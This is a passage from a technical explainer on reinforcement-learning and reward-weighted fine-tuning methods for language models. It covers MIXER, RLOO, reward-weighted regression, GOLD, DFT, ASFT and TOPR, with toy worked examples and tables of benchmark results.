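A baseline doesn't help if the model never writes anything that earns a reward. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) faced this as their main obstacle in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, where they tried to train text generators directly on BLEU and ROUGE-2 (the share of a reference text's word pairs that the output reproduces). A vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words allow between $10^{40}$ and $10^{120}$ possible outputs. REINFORCE never converged in a reasonable time when training started from random parameters.

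MIXER starts with ordinary likelihood training on reference texts, which narrows the model's effective choice at each step from all 10,000 words to roughly 50. It then introduces REINFORCE from the end of the text backwards. At first, REINFORCE trains only the last two or three words of each text, and the likelihood loss trains the rest. After some epochs, MIXER switches another two or three words to REINFORCE, and it repeats this until REINFORCE trains the whole text. The baseline is a linear regression on the network's internal state, so it depends only on earlier words.

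| Task | Metric | Likelihood training | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines for news articles | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Image captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 29.16 |

Not all of this gain is due to the reward. In translation, a rival method that used no reward but fed the model its own predictions during training reached 20.12. In summarisation, the same method scored 12.18, below plain likelihood training, so the case for the reward is stronger there. The gains were also specific to the metric. A summariser trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, against 8.16 for the likelihood-trained model.

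### Do pretrained models still need variance reduction?

Reinforcement learning now usually starts from a language model that already writes fluent text, so MIXER's first stage is already done. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this makes high variance much less of a concern than it was in earlier reinforcement learning. In a Llama model fine-tuned on dialogue, they found that after the first token, about 60% of the probability at each step lay on a single token and over 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. The model therefore samples from a small part of the enormous space of possible texts.

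One test of this argument varied λ, a setting in PPO. At λ = 1, the weight on each token uses the reward that the text received. Lower values rely more on the critic's predictions, which reduces variance but adds bias wherever the predictions are wrong. The reward fell steadily as λ went from 1 to 0, whereas some value below 1 should have done best if variance were the main problem.

They then compared whole methods, with GPT-4 judging the outputs against reference texts:

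| Method | Win rate, forum-post summaries (%) | Win rate, Llama dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE with running mean | 70.7 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 replies per prompt | 74.2 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 replies per prompt | 77.9 | 64.1 |

The λ experiment is good evidence that a critic's bias hurts more than its noise reduction helps in this setting. It doesn't show that noise is harmless. RLOO did better than the running mean, which suggests that reducing noise helps, though RLOO also trained on more replies per prompt. PPO's result on dialogue is hard to interpret because its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO, so gradient noise may have little to do with the gap between their results.

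### Measurements on reasoning models

Training can become unstable when models write thousands of tokens and get a reward only for a correct final answer. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with replies of up to 8,192 tokens and 16 replies per prompt. With the usual baselines, the model improved for hundreds of steps before the gradient suddenly surged and the scores collapsed. The estimated variance was high at that point.

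Calculating the gradient's length separately for every token would take far too much compute, so they estimate it by applying the bracketed factor from the toy example, $1 - 2\pi_i + \sum_j \pi_j^2$, to each token's probabilities. A token that the model predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing. The estimates complicate the random-walk argument. Replies of equal length differed widely in their estimated totals, and within a group the longer replies tended to have lower totals, presumably because many of their tokens were easy to predict.

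The paper's baseline is a weighted group mean, recomputed at each token, in which replies with larger accumulated gradients count for more. Training with it stayed stable, and the model's peak score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 30.3%, against 25.3% for GRPO and 24.4% for RLOO. Groups of 4 replies did about as well as groups of 32 and cut the number of generated tokens by about two thirds. The practical formula includes each reply in its own baseline, with a weight that depends on that reply, so the resulting bias does more than rescale the gradient, unlike the bias from a plain mean. With only 4 replies this bias might not be small, though the results suggest that the reduction in noise was worth it.

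*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the effect of a baseline more directly, by drawing repeated batches from a fixed pool of replies and calculating the variance of the resulting gradients. Its method averages ∇log π over correct replies only and uses the same average over all replies as the baseline. On two sets of mathematics problems and a maze task, with 4 to 128 replies per prompt, the baseline consistently lowered the variance. The reduction was largest when there were few replies and had nearly disappeared at the largest numbers. Each estimate uses only four batches, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single estimate.

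Larger groups have a cost that none of these variance figures includes. With a fixed budget of B replies, m replies per prompt leave only B/m different prompts. Choi and colleagues separate the two effects:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}},$$

where the first term comes from differences among replies to one prompt and the second from differences among prompts. For a given baseline, the first term doesn't depend on m and the second grows with it, so one reply per prompt gives the least noise. They checked this on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, with baselines computed beforehand from eight separate replies to each prompt. Eight replies per prompt consistently gave a higher variance than one, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several subjects instead of mathematics alone.

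RLOO and GRPO compute the baseline from those extra replies. The two effects can roughly cancel. Choi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of task, giving each method the same computing budget. RLOO with two replies per prompt averaged 56.4 across 17 benchmarks, and a variant of GRPO with eight averaged 56.8. POISE, which also samples two replies but predicts the baseline from the model's activations, averaged 58.1.

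## What does the loss optimise when the texts are not fresh samples?

If the training texts stay fixed and no reward is negative, the weighted loss fits the model to a distribution in which each text's probability is proportional to its probability in the training data times its reward. This goal is related to maximising expected reward but is not the same.

### The target distribution

Averaged over texts from the sampling distribution μ, the loss is

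$$-\sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -Z \sum_y p^*(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Z is the average reward of the training texts and does not depend on the model. With its minus sign, the sum on the right of the first line is the cross-entropy between p\* and the model's distribution. SFT minimises the same quantity with p\* equal to the data distribution μ. The cross-entropy is lowest when the model's distribution equals p\*, so a model that can represent p\* will reach it if trained for long enough. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes reward-weighted training this way.

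Suppose the toy model with replies A, B and C generates a large dataset at its initial probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then trains on it until the loss stops falling. Multiplying each probability by its reward gives 0, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to Z = 0.25. Dividing by Z gives the target probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, which have an expected reward of 0.70.

The first step of this training is an ordinary policy-gradient step. The push on the scores is Z(p\* − π), which starts at −0.15, +0.075 and +0.075, as before. Later, at probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, the push from the fixed dataset is zero, but the true policy gradient is still −0.12 for B and +0.12 for C. The model stops with B ahead of C because the dataset has three times as many Bs, and C's reward is only twice as high. A common mediocre answer in a real dataset can likewise outweigh a rare excellent one.

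### Reward-weighted regression

The obvious remedy is to sample from the improved model and fit again. This loop is called reward-weighted regression, after a 2007 paper by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal on robot control. It belongs to a family of methods that goes back to Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's 1997 work on expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models when some of the relevant information is hidden. If we treat the reward as the probability that a reply succeeds, then by Bayes' rule p\* is the distribution of replies given success. Each round of EM computes this distribution and then fits the model to it.

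| Rounds of sampling and fitting | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.273 | 0.727 | 0.864 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Each round multiplies a reply's probability by its reward and renormalises. After $n$ rounds the probabilities are proportional to the original ones times $r^n$, so the probability of the highest-reward reply approaches 1, however rare that reply was at first.

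The gain from one exact round has a simple formula:

$$J_{\text{new}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[r^2]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]} = J_{\text{old}} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}_\mu(r)}{J_{\text{old}}}.$$

In the first round this is 0.25 + 0.1125/0.25 = 0.70. Progress stops only when all the replies the model still writes have the same reward. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for tasks with many steps. Expected reward never falls from one round to the next, and it rises wherever the available actions differ in value. They also prove that the loop converges to an optimal policy, which earlier work had left open.

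The proof assumes strictly positive rewards, exact averages and a policy that can represent any distribution. Training a language model violates the last two. Finite batches, which make the averages inexact, are a particular problem. A batch of ten replies from the toy model contains no C about 35% of the time. Fitting such a batch to convergence would drive C's probability to zero, and no later round could bring it back. A real model's probabilities never reach exactly zero, but a good reply can still become too rare to sample.

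### A lower bound on expected reward

Fitting to p\* raised J in the toy example, and a short argument shows why. Let u be the importance ratio π/μ, a text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Expected reward is then an average over the training texts, $J = \mathbb{E}_\mu[u\,r]$. For every positive u,

$$u \ge 1 + \log u,$$

with equality only at u = 1, where the straight line on the left touches the curve on the right. Since no reward is negative, the inequality survives multiplication by r and averaging:

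$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[r\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\right)\right] = Z + \mathbb{E}_\mu[r \log \pi_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[r \log \mu].$$

Only the middle term depends on the model, and it is the negative of the weighted loss, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on J. *Efficient iterative policy optimization* (Le Roux, 2016) gives this derivation and also shows that the bound and J have the same value and gradient when π = μ.

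As the model moves away from μ, the floor drops below J by $\mathbb{E}_\mu[r(u - 1 - \log u)]$. At the toy's fitted probabilities, the ratios are 2 for B and 4 for C, so the floor is 0.25 + 0.15 log 2 + 0.1 log 4 = 0.49, while J is 0.70. If the model writes only C, J reaches its maximum of 1, but the floor is minus infinity because B has a positive reward and the model gives it zero probability. Training on fixed data therefore can't reach the best policy, because the loss is infinite when the model gives zero probability to any text in the dataset with a positive reward.

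The floor also starts from the quality of the data, not the quality of the model. If the model wrote the data, the two are equal, and any fall in the average loss below its starting value guarantees an improvement. Otherwise, training can make the model worse. For example, a model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.75, but training it to convergence on the original dataset lowers this to 0.70.

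### Correcting with importance ratios

If the program knows μ, it can multiply each text's weight by the current importance ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\, \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla J,$$

provided that μ gives some probability to every rewarded reply that the model could write. Sampling A, B and C equally often gave the wrong average pushes in an earlier example, −0.30, +0.02 and +0.28. The importance ratios there are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and including them brings the average back to −0.15, +0.075 and +0.075.

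Importance ratios can also replace the resampling in reward-weighted regression. After the first fit, B's ratio is 2 and C's is 4. Weighting the old dataset by ratio times reward gives the second-round target of 0.429 and 0.571 without any new replies. Le Roux developed this method for online advertising, where a company may show billions of advertisements but can release a new bidding policy only every few hours or days. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the program refitted the policy after each batch of 25 attempts. Refitting several times per batch worked better than refitting once, until the ratios became too noisy.

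The importance ratios are very noisy for long texts. If the model gives each token a probability 1% higher than μ does, the ratio for a 1,000-token text is about 21,000, and a few such texts can dominate a batch. Implementations therefore clip or truncate the ratios, which brings back some bias. If people wrote the training texts, μ is unknown, so the ratios cannot be computed exactly.

### Why adding a constant changes the answer

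Adding 10 to every reward only made the updates noisier on fresh samples, but on fixed texts it changes what the model learns. With rewards of 10, 10.5 and 11, the products μr are 6, 3.15 and 1.1. The target probabilities become about 0.585, 0.307 and 0.107, which give an expected reward of only 0.26 on the original scale, barely above the starting value of 0.25.

Adding a constant β to every reward adds $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log \pi_\theta]$ to the objective, which is SFT on every text in the dataset, regardless of its reward, with weight β. With β = 10, imitating the data outweighs the differences in reward. Le Roux writes the same term as a penalty, $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where the KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from μ. The penalty's gradient is zero at π = μ, so it doesn't affect the first step, but it pulls the model back once the model moves.

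Repeated sampling still reaches the right answer after a positive constant is added to every reward, but it takes longer. With 10 added, the toy example needs 34 rounds to pass the expected reward of 0.70 that it reached in one round without the shift. Where the reward's zero is arbitrary, subtracting the lowest possible reward removes the unnecessary pull towards the data, though a single very low reward can restore most of that pull. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves p\* unchanged.

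Other transformations can change even the final result. Štrupl and colleagues disprove Peters and Schaal's claim that a broad class of increasing, positive transformations preserves the optimal policy. For example, with random rewards, suppose one reply always gets 0.5, while another gets 0.9 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 0.45. Squaring the rewards changes the averages to 0.25 and 0.405, so the second reply is now preferred. Exponential weights can have the same effect.

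### Supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

Suppose a reference model answers a set of problems, a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and a training set keeps only the correct answers. SFT on this set is already reward-weighted training, because the discarded answers would have had a weight of 0. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that SFT on curated data maximises a lower bound on expected reward.

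Their example has two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right one always does. A reference policy pulls each equally often. After filtering for success, the data contain twice as many right pulls as left, so SFT learns to pull right two thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. This is higher than the reference policy's 3/4 but below the maximum of 1. The shortfall is the same effect as B's survival in the toy example.

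The reading is more of a stretch for human demonstrations, which often give one answer per prompt. The implied reward is then 1 for reproducing that answer word for word and 0 for everything else, including other correct answers. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, use this reward to rewrite the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own samples:

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

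where y\* is the demonstration and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. In the toy, if C is the demonstration, the model writes it one time in ten and the factor 1/π gives it a weight of 10, so on average the update is one SFT step on C. *GFT* (2026) likewise derives SFT as on-policy reinforcement learning with a sparse reward.

Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's weaker generalisation to the factor 1/π, which becomes very large when the model gives the demonstration a low probability. The identity is correct, but this diagnosis doesn't follow from it. SFT does not sample from the model, so the rare draw with a weight of 10 never happens. The gradient with respect to the scores at each position also never exceeds √2 in length, however improbable the token. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* identifies a further limit to the analogy when it is applied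 token by token, which is that the next token may notionally come from the model, but all the tokens before it still come from the demonstration. The case for changing the SFT weights therefore rests mostly on experiments.

### GOLD

The first of these corrections for text generators predates the current interest by several years. GOLD, short for "generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations", comes from Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*. It starts from the importance-weighted policy gradient and makes two approximations. It uses each token's own ratio instead of the product over the text, and it treats the unknown probability of each demonstration under μ as a constant. The update becomes

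$$\sum_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\hat{Q}_t\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\hat{Q}_t$ estimates the reward from token t onward. Tokens that the model already considers likely count for more. In the simplest version $\hat{Q}_t$ is the same for every demonstration. The best version for most tasks, GOLD-s, adds up the probabilities that an ordinary likelihood-trained model gives to the next few tokens.

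On a task of writing questions about a passage, GOLD-s raised BLEU from 14.23 to 16.10, while the constant-reward version reached 14.96. GOLD-s also improved the pretrained model BART from 20.68 to 21.98 and a translation model from 34.64 to 35.45. Human raters preferred GOLD-s to likelihood training. The gain was largest when the model drew each word at random from the 20 most likely, where GOLD-s scored 15.38 and likelihood training 10.08 on the question task's development set.

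The drawback is higher perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token on held-out human texts, which rose from 29 to 158 in the first question-writing experiment. The model trained with GOLD concentrates on a narrower range of outputs and gives many human-written questions very low probability. This is worthwhile if one good question is enough, but not if variety matters.

### Importance-weighted SFT

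Qin and Springenberg try to tighten the lower bound as training proceeds. They apply the inequality to π/q instead of π/μ, where q is a distribution of their choice, and obtain the loss

$$L_{\text{iw-SFT}} = -\,\frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

for each text in the filtered dataset, with π_ref as the policy that wrote it. If q equals the current model, the bound is tight and the update is the importance-weighted policy gradient. In practice q is a delayed copy of the model, with limits on the ratios to control the noise. In the two-lever example the method learns to pull right every time. Qin and Springenberg acknowledge that this is a collapse onto one action, which happens to be the correct one.

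They tested the method on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with 1,000 curated reasoning traces:

| Benchmark | SFT | iw-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 94.4 | 94.8 |

The AIME gain is three problems out of 30. The test also follows the theory only loosely, because a different model wrote the traces and its probabilities were unavailable, so Qin and Springenberg used their own starting model as π_ref. The ratio therefore measures how much more probable a trace has become since training began, and does not correct for the difference between the trained model and the model that wrote the traces. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* later used iw-SFT as a baseline and reported better final results for its own method, which limits each update as PPO does.

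### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues remove the factor 1/π by multiplying the SFT loss by the model's probability, treating that probability as a constant in the gradient. With the probability of the whole text as the weight, the update is π∇log π = ∇π, the exact policy gradient when reproducing the demonstration earns a reward of 1. The model hardly learns this way because the weights are almost zero. A 500-token demonstration whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 gets a weight below $10^{-48}$. In their test, the average mathematics score was 15.75, compared with 15.92 for the untrained model.

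Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) therefore weights each token separately:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \operatorname{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}^*)\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}^*),$$

where sg stands for the stop-gradient operation. This has the same gradient as minus the sum of the tokens' probabilities, so DFT in effect maximises a sum of probabilities where SFT maximises a sum of their logarithms. For a token with probability p, SFT pushes the token's score up by 1 − p and DFT by p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 these are 0.5 and 0.25. At p = 0.01 they are 0.99 and 0.0099, so DFT almost ignores tokens that surprise the model. Apart from GOLD's lower limit on the weights and its use of a delayed copy of the model to compute them, this is GOLD with a constant reward.

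DFT's gains were much larger than GOLD's. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.92 to 18.01 with SFT and to 31.58 with DFT. When they trained the model on its own correct answers instead, it reached 23.97 with SFT and 35.43 with DFT. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen programming model rose from 62.2 to 67.7 on the HumanEval coding test with DFT, but fell to 54.9 with SFT.

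DFT failed on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. This would be expected from DFT's weighting, because a fact the model doesn't know appears as an improbable token, and DFT gives such tokens almost no weight. DFT seems to work best where the model already has most of the skill and the demonstrations mainly bring it out.

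### Anchored SFT

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that DFT moved the model a long way from its starting point on medical questions. Their method, ASFT, adds a penalty for this:

$$L_{\text{ASFT}} = L_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where π_base is the model before fine-tuning and λ is 0.05 in the main experiments. The penalty has the same form as the one that a constant added to every reward produces, with the base model in place of μ. These are the average scores:

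| Training data | Model | Base | SFT | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 100,000 examples | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.61 | 19.15 | 26.04 | 30.50 |
| Medicine, 10,000 examples | LLaMA-2-7B | 31.38 | 33.37 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
| Medicine, 10,000 examples | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.27 | 60.02 | 45.67 | 65.86 |
| Code, 10,000 examples | LLaMA-2-7B | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 | 27.0 |

The anchor clearly repairs DFT's failures in medicine and code. Adding the penalty to plain SFT gave only 30.95 in the LLaMA medical test, so combining it with DFT matters. The gains over the alternatives are less uniform. With 30,000 mathematics examples, DFT scored slightly higher than ASFT, at 27.66 against 27.18. On the stronger Qwen model in medicine, ASFT mostly avoided damage and taught the model little. Some baseline scores are also inconsistent. DFT's average for the same LLaMA medical test is 29.19 in one comparison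 and 25.97 in another, and iw-SFT's is 36.34 or 33.04. ASFT needs the base model in memory, which raised usage from 39 to 88 gigabytes. A version that trains only a small set of added parameters used 41 gigabytes and scored 39.45.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for DFT's success. They claim that it maximises a strictly tighter lower bound on expected reward than SFT whenever the demonstrations differ in probability. Their proof compares the two bounds after dropping constants that differ between them, and the claim fails when the constants are restored. When the model still matches the reference policy, the SFT bound equals J, so no lower bound can be tighter. For instance, if B and C both count as correct in the toy example, J and the full SFT bound are both 0.4 at the starting probabilities, while the full bound for Zhu and colleagues' reading of DFT is about 0.01.

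### Disagreement over the correction

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) draws a quite different lesson from the same view of SFT. It weights each demonstration by 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the share of the model's own attempts at the problem that succeed. This weight is the advantage of a correct answer when the baseline is the model's success rate. The method estimates p̂ from two attempts per problem, so a problem that the model solves both times gets no weight. It therefore gives more weight to problems the model often fails, whereas DFT gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The two methods are not strictly incompatible, since one weights whole problems and the other single tokens, but the reinforcement-learning reading alone evidently does not determine the right correction. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* calls its own formula a surrogate and "not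 an algebraic identity".

A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this weighting scored 57.4 on MATH-500 and 26.3 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 52.2 and 17.2 after SFT. The model had scored 56.4 and 25.8 before training, so most of the difference came from SFT lowering the scores.

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* questions whether reweighting tokens during training is the best approach. A non-negative weight can weaken or strengthen the push towards a demonstrated token, but it cannot reverse the push if the token was a bad example. The paper's alternative, SCALE, runs ordinary SFT first and freezes the result. It then learns a coefficient, which can be negative, for each part of the change that SFT made, training these coefficients to make the model's predictions more certain. SCALE's average mathematics score was higher than DFT's by 5.0 and 6.1 points on two Qwen models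 that Wu and colleagues had also used, and by 1.9 points on a third.

Those margins put DFT at 32.8 and 37.5 on the two shared models, close to the 31.6 and 37.2 that Wu and colleagues reported, so DFT's gains in mathematics look reproducible. But SCALE did better after training with the unmodified SFT loss, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the factor 1/π is what limits SFT's performance.

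## What happens when some weights are negative?

When the training texts are fixed, a negative weight leaves the loss with no lower limit. A text with a weight of −1 adds log π(y|x) to the loss, and this term falls towards minus infinity as the text's probability approaches zero. Negative weights are common because many programs give wrong answers a reward of −1 or subtract a baseline from every reward.

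### A push that does not fade

Suppose a dataset contains reply A, the worst of the toy model's three replies, with a weight of −1. Each training step pushes A's score down by 1 − π, where π is A's current probability. If the model instead samples fresh replies, it writes A only a fraction π of the time, so the average push is π(1 − π).

| Probability of A | Push on A, fixed text | Average push on A, fresh samples |
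|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.24 |
| 0.06 | −0.94 | −0.056 |
| 0.006 | −0.994 | −0.006 |

When training on a fixed text A, the push against A grows as A becomes rarer. The push fades when training on fresh samples, because the model hardly ever writes A. A positive weight doesn't have this problem even on fixed texts, since its push of 1 − π shrinks to zero as the text's probability π approaches 1.

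In the toy example, the runaway affects only A's score. A language model uses the same parameters for every text, so pushing the probability of an already improbable text down further also disturbs the probabilities of the texts it should write.

Positive and negative replies can contribute unequally to the loss even when their weights sum to zero. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that they do not cancel when the loss uses only the current model's log-probabilities. For example, with weights of +1 and −1, a good reply with probability 0.5 contributes 0.7 to the loss and a bad one with probability 0.001 contributes −6.9.

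### The baseline as a pull or a push

Nicolas Le Roux, Marc Bellemare and colleagues analyse the problem in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* by splitting the loss into KL divergences. With a baseline c and texts from a fixed distribution μ, the loss is, up to a constant,

$$R^+\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^+ \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\;-\;R^-\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^- \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\;-\;c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

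Here μ⁺ is the distribution over texts with positive rewards in which each text's probability is proportional to its probability under μ times its reward, and R⁺ is the sum of those products. μ⁻ and R⁻ are defined the same way for texts with negative rewards, using the absolute value of the reward.

Minimising the first term pulls the model towards well-scored texts. The second term pushes it away from badly scored texts, and since a KL divergence has no upper limit, the model can always lower the loss by moving further away. The effect of the third term depends on the sign of the baseline c. A negative c amounts to adding a constant to every reward, which pulls the model towards all of the data, as in the previous section, while a positive c pushes it away from all of the data.

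If the baseline c is no higher than the lowest reward, every weight r − c is at least zero and the loss has a lower bound. But with rewards of 1 and −1, setting c = −1 gives correct answers a weight of 2 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so the model learns nothing from the wrong answers.

### Truncating the ratio for negative texts

Importance ratios offer another way out. Multiplying a negative text's weight by π/μ makes the push fade as the text becomes improbable, just as it does under fresh sampling. The ratios are noisy for long texts, so *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* truncates them, with separate limits for positive and negative rewards:

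$$\sum_{y:\,r \ge 0} \mu \left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\right]_{a^+}^{b^+} r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta \;+\; \sum_{y:\,r<0} \mu \left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\right]_{a^-}^{b^-} r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta.$$

The brackets force the ratio into the range from a to b. Different limits give several familiar methods:

| Method | Range for positive texts | Range for negative texts | Does the loss have a lower limit? |
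|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted SFT | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 | Yes |
| Naive REINFORCE on fixed texts | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | No |
| Full importance sampling | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ | Yes, but noisy updates |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| TOPR | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes |

TOPR, the paper's own method, therefore trains on positive texts exactly as reward-weighted SFT does and applies a ratio, capped at 1, only to the negative ones:

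$$\nabla J_{\text{TOPR}} = \sum_{y:\,r \ge 0} \mu\, r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta + \sum_{y:\,r<0} \mu \left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\right]_0^1 r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta.$$

In code, this takes two more lines than the plain weighted loss:

```
ratio = exp(text_logp - old_logp)     # old_logp: stored at sampling time
scale = where(weight >= 0, 1, minimum(ratio, 1))
loss  = -stop_gradient(scale * weight) * text_logp
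```

The asymmetry exists because a good text that has become improbable has a ratio near zero, and multiplying by that ratio would almost stop the model from relearning it. For a bad text, this effect is desirable. The lower bound on expected reward from the previous section also holds only for positive rewards. A negative reward reverses the inequality, so the logarithm gives an upper bound, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee a higher expected reward. If the lower truncation limit on the ratio for negative texts is above zero, the loss becomes unbounded again.

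Suppose the toy model trains on a fixed dataset of its own initial replies, with a baseline of 0.25. The weights of A, B and C are then −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Under TOPR, the push on A shrinks to zero as A's probability does, and the model settles at probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Its expected reward is 0.75, compared with 0.70 when it trains on the unshifted rewards. The improvement comes from the baseline, which makes C's weight three times B's instead of twice.

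### Results on mathematics problems

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH (high-school competition level). Each set had about 7,500 training problems, and the model wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K problem and 32 to each MATH problem. Correct solutions got a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1, with no baseline or KL penalty. The model then trained on these stored solutions in a single pass, moving steadily further from the version that wrote them.

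Naive REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end of training on GSM8K, most of the model's outputs were degenerate and lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer. PPO stopped improving because its clip removes a text's gradient once the ratio has moved too far. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse reply, did better than both but much worse than TOPR. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the share of problems that the model solved in one attempt.

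Dropping the incorrect solutions gave stable training but substantially lower accuracy. This is a little surprising, because with only two reward values, a model that fits the correct solutions perfectly writes nothing else, so a toy model would not need the incorrect ones. Their benefit must come from differences between real models and the toy model, such as limited training and the need to generalise to new problems. The largest test-set gains were on questions the model had rarely or never solved.

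The case for truncating the importance ratio is weaker than the case for using the ratio at all. Full importance sampling did as well as TOPR under the default settings. These included gradient clipping, which shrinks any update larger than a set limit. TOPR did better when the experimenters raised that limit from 1 to 100 and used a dataset in which 60% of the solutions were incorrect. It still improved on the original model, while full importance sampling increased the share of bad reasoning from 12% to 31%.

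### The best share of positive examples

With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline c changes the weight of each correct solution to 1 − c and the size of each incorrect solution's weight to 1 + c. If a fraction p of the solutions is correct, their share of the total weight is

$$\tilde p = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1+c)}.$$

If half the dataset is correct, a baseline of 0.8 gives the positive examples a total weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the negative examples a total weight, in absolute value, of 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. The effective share of positives is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 10%.

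*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* varied this share from 1% to 100%, using one dataset with 10% correct solutions and another with 50%. With both datasets, accuracy on GSM8K was highest at an effective share of about 10–20% and fell markedly when the share exceeded 50%. The best range was the same on MATH, where the tests used the dataset with 10% correct solutions. Choosing the solutions to reach a given share worked slightly better than using a baseline to reach it.

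The usual baseline, the average reward, is c = 2p − 1. Substituting this into the formula gives a share of 50%, whatever p is. A share of 10–20% therefore means that the baseline is above the average reward and that mistakes get more total weight than successes.

One explanation is that negative examples shift training towards difficult problems. Correct solutions come mostly from easy problems, so a dataset of correct solutions contains few hard problems. A sampling method based on this idea keeps one correct solution per problem and fills the rest of the dataset with incorrect ones. Over several rounds of generation and training on GSM8K, it reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. On MATH, it helped less in the early rounds, when correct solutions were still scarce.

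### Lowering the baseline instead

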